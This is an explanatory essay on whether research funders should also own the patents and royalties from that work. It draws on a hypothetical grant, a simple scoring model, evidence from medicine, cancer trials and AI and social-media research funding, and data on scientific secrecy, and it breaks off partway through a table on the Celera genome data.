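# Separating the Funding of Research from the Ownership of Its Patents and Royalties

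## Who pays, who chooses, who owns and who profits

Governments, charities, universities and companies pay for research. Most of it produces knowledge that anyone may use, but some produces inventions, whose owners can charge for their use. Often the funder also owns the patents, takes a cut of the sales or holds shares in the company that sells the product, which gives it a financial reason to prefer some projects to others. Some institutions have therefore separated funding from ownership, while others think the two do more good together. The question also arises in AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. There the financial interest is usually in company shares and access to models, and seldom in patent royalties.

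A research project has up to four roles: somebody pays for it, somebody chooses the question from all those the same money could have funded, somebody may own the result, and somebody may receive money when it is used. A drug company working in its own laboratories fills all four. When a mathematician on a public grant proves a theorem, nobody owns it or earns royalties from it, so only the first two roles are filled. Most of the arguments concern the many arrangements between these two cases.

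### What there is to own

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention, which may be a product or a process. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. In return, the owner can stop others from making, using or selling it commercially, generally for 20 years from the filing date and only in the places that granted the patent. Finding infringers and taking them to court is mostly up to the owner.

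Copyright covers the expression of an idea in a text, drawing, database or computer program, and leaves the underlying ideas and methods free for anyone to use. It arises automatically in most countries. In some, the economic rights belong to the author's employer from the start, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on copyright.

A trade secret is information that is worth money because few people know it and whose holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It needs no registration and has no expiry date. However, WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets warns that the holder cannot stop a rival who discovers the secret independently or by buying the product and taking it apart. An independent inventor may even patent it. Anyone with a patentable result therefore has to decide whether to publish it under a patent or keep it secret.

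Title means legal ownership of such a right. An owner can sell title, or keep it and grant a licence, which is permission to use the invention for an agreed purpose, place and period. An exclusive licence goes to one user, and a company that must spend years turning a laboratory result into a product will often insist on one. Non-exclusive licences can go to any number of users, which suits a research tool that every laboratory needs. *Managing University Intellectual Property in the Public Interest*, a committee report for the US National Research Council edited by Merrill and Mazza (2010), reports survey figures showing that American research institutions signed 4,391 licences in 2007, of which 1,805 were exclusive.

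A patent owner may charge a company a royalty for a licence, usually a percentage of sales, or accept shares in the company. A royalty depends on sales of the licensed product, while the value of shares depends on everything that affects the company. A shareholder can therefore gain from a promising result, or lose from a disappointing one, years before the product has any sales. One study that Merrill and Mazza cite found that universities earned more on average when they took shares than when they took royalties alone, although its data came largely from the 1990s, when technology stocks did well.

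Between 1950 and 1981, a university that had supported an invention might accept something less than ownership, according to *American University Patent Policies*, a timeline on the website of the American Association of University Professors. It might take repayment of its costs, a share of the royalties, a non-exclusive licence or a "shop right", which lets an employer use an employee's invention without owning it.

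### One grant, from award to royalties

Suppose a charity, the Orchard Fund, has $2 million to spend on apple scab, a fungal disease. Two laboratories apply. One wants to develop an antifungal coating for the trees, and the other wants to work out a pruning calendar that keeps the fungus from spreading. The Fund's advisers estimate that the calendar would save growers $30 million over the years, and that the coating would save them $25 million after they have paid for it. The coating is patentable, but nobody could realistically charge for the calendar.

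Suppose the Fund picks the coating. The laboratory applies for a patent in the second year, and testing and approval take up the first ten of the patent's twenty years. A manufacturer then holds an exclusive licence for the remaining ten years at a royalty of 5 per cent. It sells $20 million worth of coating a year, so it pays $1 million a year in royalties. The total of $10 million is five times the original $2 million grant, enough to fund five more grants of that size. This example ignores legal fees and the inventors' share.

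When the Fund fills all four roles, the calendar is ahead by $5 million in its advisers' estimates, but the coating is ahead by $10 million in the Fund's own accounts. The table shows cases where someone else fills one of the roles and the Fund keeps the other three.

| What moves out | Who chooses | Who holds title | What the Fund receives if the coating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The Fund | The Fund | $10 million |
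| The choice | An outside panel | The Fund | $10 million |
| Title | The Fund | A patent-holding body | $8 million |
| The income | The Fund | The Fund | Nothing |
| The payment | The Fund | The Fund | $10 million, with no grant to pay for |

A panel with no stake in the coating would presumably choose the calendar, since the estimates favor it. But the Fund still appoints the panel and writes the call for proposals, and a call for "new products against apple scab" would have ruled out the calendar before the panel met.

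Transferring ownership of the patent achieves less, though it looks more drastic. Suppose a patent-holding body, an organisation that owns and licenses patents on inventions from researchers elsewhere, takes over the patent and negotiates with the manufacturer. It keeps $2 million and sends $8 million to the Fund. The Fund no longer owns the patent, but it still gains $8 million from having chosen the coating.

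If the Fund keeps title but pledges the royalties to a hospital, for example, the coating is no longer financially attractive to the Fund, which also loses the money for five future grants. As owner, the Fund still decides who may use the coating and on what terms, so one party can control an invention while another receives the income from it.

Changing who pays can make matters worse. If a government supplies the $2 million while the Fund still chooses the projects, owns the patents and collects the royalties, the Fund loses nothing when the coating fails. American universities are in a partly similar position because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets them own inventions from federally funded research. However, federal agencies decide which proposals get the grants.

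The Orchard Fund is also very lucky. According to two decades of survey data in Merrill and Mazza, only 0.5 per cent of university licence agreements bring in more than $1 million in royalties. An average institution, signing about ten a year, could expect one such licence every 20 years. If the coating had even a one-in-200 chance of earning its $10 million, the expected income would be $50,000, which is trivial beside a $5 million difference in benefit to growers. People who stand to receive royalties do not always make this calculation.

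### Four degrees of separation

Disclosure is the mildest remedy. The Fund tells applicants, reviewers and the public that it stands to earn royalties from the coating, and changes nothing else. Outsiders can then discount its decisions, provided they have some idea by how much. Institutions often attach a review to the disclosure. An archived version of Washington University in St. Louis' *Conflicts of Interest* policy provides for formal review when a company has a financial interest in the university's research and the university either could receive significant royalties from the company or holds shares in it that are not publicly traded.

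A firewall goes further by barring people with a financial interest from funding decisions. At the Orchard Fund, the licensing staff would stay away from grant meetings, and the grant officers would never see a royalty forecast. The firewall would be weakest at the top of the organisation, where one director answers for both budgets. A strict firewall would also remove much of the licensing staff's exposure to wider questions about how research is funded and carried out. The committee behind Merrill and Mazza saw a strong theoretical case, and some evidence, that university licensing offices do better with this exposure. It wanted those offices to be close to research management, for instance under the same vice provost.

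Structural separation puts funding and ownership into legally distinct bodies with different boards and accounts, so the people who award the grants owe no duty to the patent business. The Research Corporation, an American charity founded in 1912, split in this way in 1987. But as the Orchard Fund's $8 million shows, a financial incentive can survive the separation. If the patent body's profits return to the funder, the funder still earns more from a patentable project than from an unpatentable one. The Association of American Universities' Task Force on Research Accountability allowed for such indirect interests. Under its definition, a university may have an institutional conflict of interest when "an affiliated foundation or organization" has a financial interest in a company that has a stake in a faculty member's project.

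A funder has a financial stake in its choice of research if its receipts vary with that choice. Suppose the patent body promised the Orchard Fund $500,000 a year whether or not it had a coating to license. The Fund would have no financial reason to prefer the coating as long as the patent body could keep up the payments. But if the patent body had little else to license, the payments would depend on the coating, and the Fund would again have a reason to prefer it. A loan to the patent body, an option on its shares or an understanding about future donations could also give the Fund such a reason, and none of these would necessarily be recorded as a royalty.

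A funder with no financial link receives no royalties, owns no shares and expects neither. It can avoid taking a stake in the first place, or divest by selling or giving away what it holds. Its staff will still have ambitions, friends and former students, which a rule about money does not address.

### Why separate them, and why not

The main argument for separation is that whoever chooses a project should not gain from the choice. It rests on an account of conflict of interest that the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) set out for medicine. Professionals have primary interests, such as valid research, and secondary ones, such as income, which are usually legitimate in themselves. A conflict of interest exists when a situation creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. A director of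 the Orchard Fund would therefore have a conflict even if personal gain never influenced their decisions.

Such a director might well resent this and ask critics to judge the decision on its merits. The National Academies reply that outsiders can seldom establish motives, and that many cannot assess a technical decision, or can do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close, with respectable reasons on each side. The $25 million and the $30 million are both guesses, and a director who favoured the coating could adjust either figure without lying. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, though these may corrupt people just as much.

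Opponents of separation can use the same figures. With the Fund's $10 million added to the growers' $25 million, the coating is worth $35 million, more than the calendar. If the Fund spends its royalties on five good projects, the director who took the income into account chose well, and a funder with no stake would have backed the less valuable project. This is the case for letting an owner spend royalties on more research. For inventions from federally funded work, the Bayh-Dole Act requires American universities to share royalties with the inventors and spend the balance on research and education.

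Licensing income is usually small. In the 2007 figures that Merrill and Mazza report, the median institution's licensing income equalled 0.9 per cent of its research spending, and a few very high earners pulled the mean up to 4.1 per cent. Most university offices for technology transfer (the work of patenting research results and licensing them to companies) appeared to spend more than they brought in. These figures are old, and a charity with a stake in one successful drug could earn much more. But the hope of income can influence even a funder that never receives any. The committee advised universities not to base their patenting on the hope of income, because they were unlikely to succeed and ran a high risk of distorting how they spread their inventions.

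An owner can also impose access terms, which seems a stronger reason to keep patents. The same committee urged universities to reserve the right of non-profit organisations to use licensed inventions, to set milestones so that an exclusive licensee cannot leave an invention undeveloped, and to provide for needs that commercial terms would not meet, such as medicines and crops for developing countries. Only someone with authority over the patent can write such clauses into a licence. The Orchard Fund, for example, might require the manufacturer to sell the coating at cost to small growers. It could do this without keeping the royalties, either by keeping title and giving the income away or by transferring title to a patent-holding body on condition that every licence protects the small growers.

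## How a financial interest changes which questions are studied

A short formula can describe how a funder's own return affects its choices. Suppose a funder is comparing projects that all cost the same, and ranks them by

s + θr

where s is the project's value to society, r is the return the funder expects for itself, and θ (theta) is the weight it gives to that return. At θ = 0 the funder ignores its own income, and at θ = 1 it values a unit of income as much as a unit of public benefit. The formula and the numbers that follow are an illustration, and they do not describe any real funder.

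Suppose project A has s = 10 and r = 0, and project B has s = 6 and r = 5. The funder scores A at 10 for any θ and B at 6 + 5θ, so the funder prefers B when θ exceeds 0.8.

The return can also be negative. Suppose Project C would test whether a product in which the funder has a stake is harming people. It has the highest social value of the three, s = 12, but the funder expects to lose money from the findings, so r = −5. C drops below A once θ exceeds 0.4, and below B once θ exceeds 0.6.

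| θ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 12 | C, A, B |
| 0.5 | 10 | 8.5 | 9.5 | A, C, B |
| 0.7 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.5 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 7 | B, A, C |

A funder at θ = 0.5 would never choose the lucrative project B over A and might consider itself incorruptible, but it would still not fund the safety study.

A funder can have a positive θ even if nobody there is greedy. Suppose employees receive none of the income and all of it goes into next year's grants, where each unit buys 0.9 units of social value. A funder that cares only about society should then set θ at 0.9, which puts B first and C last. The case for B is that the Orchard Fund's royalties would pay for more good projects. But the same arithmetic would lead a well-meaning charity to decline to check its own product for harm. θ stays above zero as long as next year's budget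 depends on r. It could fall to zero if the income went to somebody else, or if a government cut the funder's grant by a dollar for every dollar of royalties.

The size of r matters as much as θ. With the Orchard Fund's figures in millions of dollars, the pruning calendar has s = 30 and r = 0, and the coating has s = 25 and r = 10, so the coating ranks higher once θ exceeds 0.5. With a one-in-200 chance of success, however, r is only 0.05 and θ would have to exceed 100. Most of the evidence below comes from companies with products already on sale. Their returns are larger and more certain, so the evidence probably overstates the effect on a charity with a few untested patents.

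The model also treats s as known, but it is usually a guess, like the estimates of the Orchard Fund's advisers. A director who wants B to win can keep θ at zero and still favor B by persuading himself that its social value is 13 rather than 6.

### How the preference reaches the research

A financial interest acts most directly through the choice of projects. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40 per cent examined lack of physical activity as a risk factor for conditions such as obesity and diabetes, and 10 per cent examined highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and every one of these projects may have been sound, but the imbalance between the topics is a problem that nobody can see by reading one paper.

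New industries begin funding research early. Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, and the next month two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies. According to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*, the topics included the medicinal potential of the plant's compounds, the genetics of growing it in cold climates, laboratory methods for producing the compounds, and cannabis as a response to the opioid crisis. All four are reasonable subjects, and a cannabis company could profit from favourable findings on any of them.

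A sponsor can also choose researchers and let them pick their own topics. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection", where a company funds researchers whose methods and interests already suit it and does not interfere. In their example from medicine, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent partly because of the money, and nobody had to change their mind or falsify anything.

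Designing a study also involves choosing a question, on a smaller scale. A drug trial compares the drug with something else, and a doctor would often like that to be the best existing treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most of the industry-funded trials used a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug works, but it doesn't help a patient choose between two companies' drugs. A head-to-head trial would be more useful for that choice, but could easily have a negative r for the sponsor.

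The choice of statistical threshold can have a similar effect. Scientists usually treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used a looser 10 per cent threshold in internal research on benefits to well-being. In a collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election, the researchers found a 2.6 per cent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The probability of a result at least that extreme arising by chance was 1.5 per cent before they corrected for testing many outcomes and 7.6 per cent afterwards, so they reported no significant effect. They were right to make the correction, but the corrected result would have counted as significant under the 10 per cent threshold.

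Companies can also suppress research after they have the results. Scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also reported that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Publishing only successes is a milder form of suppression. Facebook employees published a paper on an intervention that was followed by a large fall in hate speech, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on interventions that had failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many attempts the company made before this one.

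A company that can suppress results may be willing to fund Project C, since it can learn about the harm and avoid most of the loss by keeping the results secret. But the 12 units of social value largely depend on other people learning about the harm too.

Researchers outside a company may also hold back if they rely on it for money or data. Social media companies used to give academics fairly generous access through application programming interfaces, which let one program request data from another, but most have since cut this back. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) suggest that fear of losing access may discourage researchers from publishing work based on data they collected without permission.

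Self-censorship of this kind is plausible but very hard to measure, because an abandoned paper leaves no record. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on*, a study of the biomedical research agenda, warns that researchers in surveys and interviews may overlook outside influences on their own choices. *The 'snowball effect'*, on early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes that there has been little study of how researchers decide whether to seek this funding.

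Over a longer period, funding also influences who enters a field and who rises in it. Grants lead to publications and publications to jobs, and people in senior jobs review papers and train students. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals for past funding, collaboration or employment linking each of the 1,210 authors to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such a tie for 21 per cent of the authors and 34 per cent of the academics who had edited the papers. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. The data cannot show whether company support made these researchers prominent or companies sought out researchers who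 were already prominent.

### What medical researchers have measured

Researchers have measured sponsorship for longer in medicine than in any other field. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, a typical study groups the trials of one class of drugs by who paid for them and compares the outcomes. This is possible because most trial reports declare their funding. Sponsorship's effect on the choice of topic is harder to study because journals do not list the questions that went unfunded.

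*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining it into a single estimate. The reviewers searched three databases for work up to September 2017 and included 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor at a point in time and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities it can sell. Seven analysed internal company documents and described how companies had reshaped whole fields by prioritising topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could influence research priorities.

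In an interview reported in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri said that the medical industry tends to fund research on drugs and devices, which can bring in large incomes, while food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients and neglect overall diets. A company can advertise a cereal with an added vitamin, but it can't own the habit of eating vegetables. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)* makes the same point about prevention, which competes with the market for treatments. The Orchard Fund's pruning calendar had this problem too.

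Companies pay for research they can use. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, a Cambridge University Press article on Fabbri's food research, concedes that this may be self-evident. It is harder to tell whether the money changes what everyone else studies. If a soft drink company pays for an exercise study by researchers who would otherwise have been idle, the public has gained a study and lost nothing. But if those researchers would otherwise have been studying sugar, the exercise study has replaced a sugar study. Comparing topics by sponsor cannot distinguish these cases. Internal company documents are better evidence of intent, though companies whose documents become public may well be among the worst offenders. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites conflicting evidence on universities, with some empirical work finding that collaboration with industry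 had skewed academic agendas towards private needs and other work finding that it had not significantly done so.

The evidence on results is stronger than the evidence on topics. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on drug and device research. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, although the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. Only four papers had usable data on harms, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show in which direction sponsored studies differed, if they did.

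Careless methods do not seem to explain this. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how trials assigned patients to treatments or followed them up, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), a press release about the review, lists other possible explanations, including how the question is framed, how the study is designed, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. There is some evidence of spin, because results and conclusions agreed less often in the sponsored studies.

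More favourable results could also have an innocent explanation. Large trials are expensive, so a company will prefer to run them on drugs it already has good reason to think will work. That would produce more favourable results even if no individual trial were biased. The financial interest would still affect which questions are studied, but in a fairly harmless way.

Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice, 35 of which tested the drinks in an intervention. Industry was the sole sponsor of 16 of these studies, and none reported an unfavourable result. Seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding did. The numbers are small, but at the same rate, about six of the 16 industry-funded studies would have reported unfavourable results.

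### Patents and the length of a cancer trial

All of this evidence concerns sponsors with a product to defend. The most relevant study for a funder that owns patents is about cancer drugs. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) asked whether private companies avoid long projects, either because they are short-termist or because the patent system gives every invention the same term, however long it takes to reach the market.

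A company usually files its patent when it makes the invention, so the testing that follows uses up part of the patent's term. A 20-year patent leaves 12 years of protected sales if testing takes eight years, but only two if testing takes 18. *Do fixed patent terms distort innovation* (2013), an earlier draft, notes that in extreme cases the patent expires before the product goes on sale. In the model, a long trial reduces r and may not change s.

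Cancer is a good place to study this effect because trial lengths vary so much. A trial has to run until researchers can see whether patients live longer, which may not take long for late-stage cancer but can take many years for early-stage cancer or prevention. Budish and colleagues used newly assembled data on cancer trials and found that private investment went disproportionately to shorter projects. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* reports their estimate that this pattern led to 890,000 lost life-years among people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. That figure depends on what the missing research would have discovered, so it is much less certain than the pattern in investment.

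The companies put money into projects whose patents would last, and patients with early-stage cancer had fewer trials, even though no company needed to hide a result or pressure a scientist. The economists' 2013 working paper considers three remedies: subsidies for the neglected research, changes to the design of patents, and surrogate endpoints, which are earlier signs of success that let a trial finish before researchers know how long patients live. In the model, all three make long projects more attractive to companies that care as much about profit as before. A funder could instead stop collecting royalties, so that the patent no longer influenced the funder's choices, but this would leave the manufacturer's incentives unchanged.

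High returns may also draw money towards cancer as a whole. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of approved cancer drugs, cites 4,006 randomised trials of cancer drugs in 2017, about half of all pharmaceutical trials, and suggests that other diseases may have received less research as a result. However, cancer also kills a great many people, so its high share of trials does not by itself show that it receives too much research.

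### What researchers have measured in AI and social media

Studies of technology research are newer, and the effects they find are smaller or less certain. The 2026 social media study by Bak-Coleman and colleagues is the closest to the medical work on agendas. It found ties to the four companies in 49 per cent of 295 papers, while only 20 per cent of the papers disclosed one anywhere in the text. The researchers then grouped the papers into five topics by the sources they cited in common. If the companies had no preference among topics, each topic should have had a similar proportion of papers with company ties. The proportions were similar for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks, but ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

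This is what one would expect if companies preferred to have people study users rather than products. But a "tie" here could be a grant, a job or a past co-author at a company, and it counted even if the paper was about a different company's platform. The researchers say they cannot establish whether company ties changed anyone's priorities. They also had to rely on public records, which included only 14 per cent of the years of company funding listed on the academic editors' CVs, so some of the papers that appeared independent probably had company ties.

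In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and their colleagues (2025) used funding information from 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences to identify who had paid for the research. The share with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. They counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so the figures include smaller companies as well as Big Tech.

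One study measured the breadth of AI research by which fields the papers cited. The ten most-cited fields received 77 per cent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 per cent in papers with public or non-profit funding, and 72 per cent in papers with no declared funding. Company-funded papers were therefore the narrowest, but by only two percentage points among funded papers. Citations are also an indirect measure of topic, since a paper on medical uses of AI might cite mostly computer science.

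Company-funded papers receive more attention than other papers, which could give their topics more influence over later work. Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each. The index does not rise in proportion to the size of a group, so dividing it by the number of papers favours small groups, and the company-funded group is the smallest. Median citation counts give a fairer comparison. The median is 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those with none, so the gap between the two funded groups is about twofold rather than threefold.

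Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of company and university research on AI safety in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model. Company research concentrated on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias came largely from universities.

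Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses of AI, such as medicine and finance, and with problems such as misinformation and manipulation. These subjects appeared in 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers. The difference is modest, and it does not run in the same direction for every subject. The table gives the counts they report, adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, and percentages calculated from their totals of 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

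| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Effects on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
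| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Companies published proportionally less than universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, and twice as much on accuracy. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so companies have a commercial reason to work on that. Companies and universities did about the same small amount of work on manipulation and flattery, which might be good for business. Most of the company counts are in single figures, so a handful of extra papers would change these comparisons. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words.

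Overall, companies devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability (16 per cent) than universities did (12 per cent).

### Is it the money?

Companies could be studying what they are best equipped to study. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the data, computing power and engineering talent needed for leading AI research have become concentrated in private laboratories. If only a few companies can examine the internals of the most capable models, it makes sense for them to do that and leave medical ethics to universities, several of which have their own hospitals. In the model, this means dropping the assumption that projects cost the same for everybody. An alignment experiment might take a company a week of computer time and be impossible for a university. Even a company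 with θ = 0 would then have a distinctive research agenda.

Some evidence suggests that companies do have this advantage. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work in which companies focused on fields that deep learning had transformed, such as computer vision and language, and in which papers written jointly with universities were more likely than others to produce novel and important knowledge. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 analysis in which papers from industrial teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited. Cutting companies off from academic research could therefore harm research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, among the sharpest critics of industry influence, say in their 2025 article that they do not want an absolute firewall.

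But this defence explains what companies study better than what they leave out. Companies have usage logs, incident reports and the results of their own tests. Strauss and colleagues argue that this makes them the best placed to study harm after release, but that they have the least incentive to do so publicly because the findings could lead to lawsuits or regulation. If companies simply studied what they were best able to study, we would expect them to lead research on manipulation and misinformation. They may have studied these subjects privately, in which case their financial interest affected what they published rather than which questions they chose. Privacy law could also prevent them from publishing some of this work.

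Researchers' beliefs also affect which questions they study. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that prioritizes existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a good reason to work on alignment whether or not they own shares in an AI company. If they do own shares, a count of papers cannot show whether the belief or the financial interest mattered more to their choice.

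Even researchers with no commercial interest have preferences and limited budgets. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 71 per cent of whom worked in academia, and interviewed 17. Respondents generally agreed that research with human subjects was valuable, but many lacked the time, money or access to subjects to do it. Technical researchers tended to value it less. Experiments on persuasion or emotional dependence need human subjects, so some of the gap in the table would probably exist even if nobody owned shares.

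A company's preferred topics get more money whether it changes researchers' minds or picks researchers who already agree with it, so the difference may not matter much for a field's agenda. It does matter whether the company prefers those topics because of its financial interest or because of its abilities, since a company that gave up its stake in the results would still have the same data, models and staff. The cancer study is more persuasive on this point than any of the AI studies, because a company that can test drugs for late-stage cancer can presumably test at least some for early-stage cancer too. None of the AI studies follows a funder before and after it acquired or sold a stake. A foundation that sold its shares in an AI company but kept the same staff and budget would provide a much better test, particularly if it published the proposals it rejected before and after the sale.

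## What patent ownership does to secrecy and follow-on research

Suppose the Orchard Fund's antifungal coating works. The researchers want to publish, but the Fund's licensing staff ask them to wait, because in most countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent can no longer get one. The United States lets inventors apply up to a year after publishing, but an inventor who relies on this may lose the chance of a patent in Europe.

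### From a result to a licence

Researchers first submit an invention disclosure, a confidential form that tells the technology transfer office what they have found, who contributed and whom they have already told. If the office thinks the invention is worth the legal fees, it files a patent application, and the researchers can then publish safely. Getting to that point can take a few weeks, or much longer if the office is busy or wants more data for the application. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing, so other people can read how the coating works even if the researchers never write a paper.

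The office then looks for a company to license the invention. Meanwhile, other laboratories may want to build on it. Suppose one of them could adapt the coating for pears at a cost of $3 million, and the pear coating would earn $5 million. If the laboratory negotiates a license before it starts, the two sides can divide a $2 million profit and both gain. But if it develops the pear coating first, it has already spent the $3 million, and the owner can bargain over the full $5 million. An even split would then give the laboratory $2.5 million, which is $500,000 less than it spent, so a laboratory that expects this won't start.

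Economists call this problem hold-up. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, discusses why early negotiation often fails to solve it, though in principle it should. The laboratory has to reveal its idea to an owner who might copy it, and the owner may not know the laboratory's costs. If the pear coating would cost $4 million to develop but the owner believes it would cost $3 million, the owner might demand $1.5 million and stop a worthwhile project. Williams cites data on chemicals and pharmaceuticals showing that the parties had agreed only 23 per cent of licences in advance.

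### How often scientists hold back

Blumenthal (1997) surveyed life scientists at American universities and received 2,167 replies, a response rate of 64 per cent. Of those who replied, 410, or about a fifth, had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Some wanted time to apply for a patent or negotiate over one, and others wanted to protect their scientific lead. According to slides by Krimsky (2018), 28 per cent of the 410 had wanted to delay results they considered undesirable, and 9 per cent of all respondents had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists. Blumenthal concluded that withholding was not widespread but was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty.

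Eric Campbell and colleagues later asked 3,000 scientists at 100 institutions about requesting data from others, and 1,849 replied, about 62 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Selfish Science*. The Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47 per cent of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published result had been refused at least once in three years.

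The 9 per cent and the 47 per cent can both be right because one uncooperative scientist can refuse many colleagues. People may also forget refusing a request more easily than being refused. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, found a similar gap between the 23 per cent who had failed to get material connected with published research and the 8 per cent who admitted refusing such a request.

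Patents may account for only a small part of this secrecy. According to KevinMD (2011), a medical blog, Campbell's respondents said that sharing took too much effort or that they wanted to protect publications they or their students were planning. They worried only a little about commercial value. *Codifying Collegiality*, an article on data-sharing policy, points out that a scientist who shares can lose a scientific lead as well as money. A mathematician with no prospect of a patent might hide a half-finished proof to protect such a lead.

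Commercial involvement still seems to matter. In another analysis led by Blumenthal, 44 per cent of geneticists and 32 per cent of other life scientists reported withholding data. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that those who withheld data were more likely to have relationships with industry beyond research funding. This is only a correlation. Scientists whom companies want to work with probably also get more requests for data, so they have more chances to refuse.

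### Genes, mice and access

Economists have looked for cases in which access to material changed for reasons unrelated to the value of the research, because surveys cannot show what other scientists would have done with material they did not get.

Celera, a company formed in 1998, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical units in our DNA. The public project gave its results away. Celera released a draft in 2001 but controlled the data by contract. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use them in non-commercial research, but users had to promise not to redistribute them, and anyone who wanted to use them commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. They paid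 even though the public project was expected to release all the same genes by 2003.

Williams identified 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the known total, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. The table compares them with 2,851 genes that the public project released that year. The last column adjusts for the number of papers published on each gene between 1970 and 2000.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes | Difference | Adjusted difference |
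|---|---|---|---|---|
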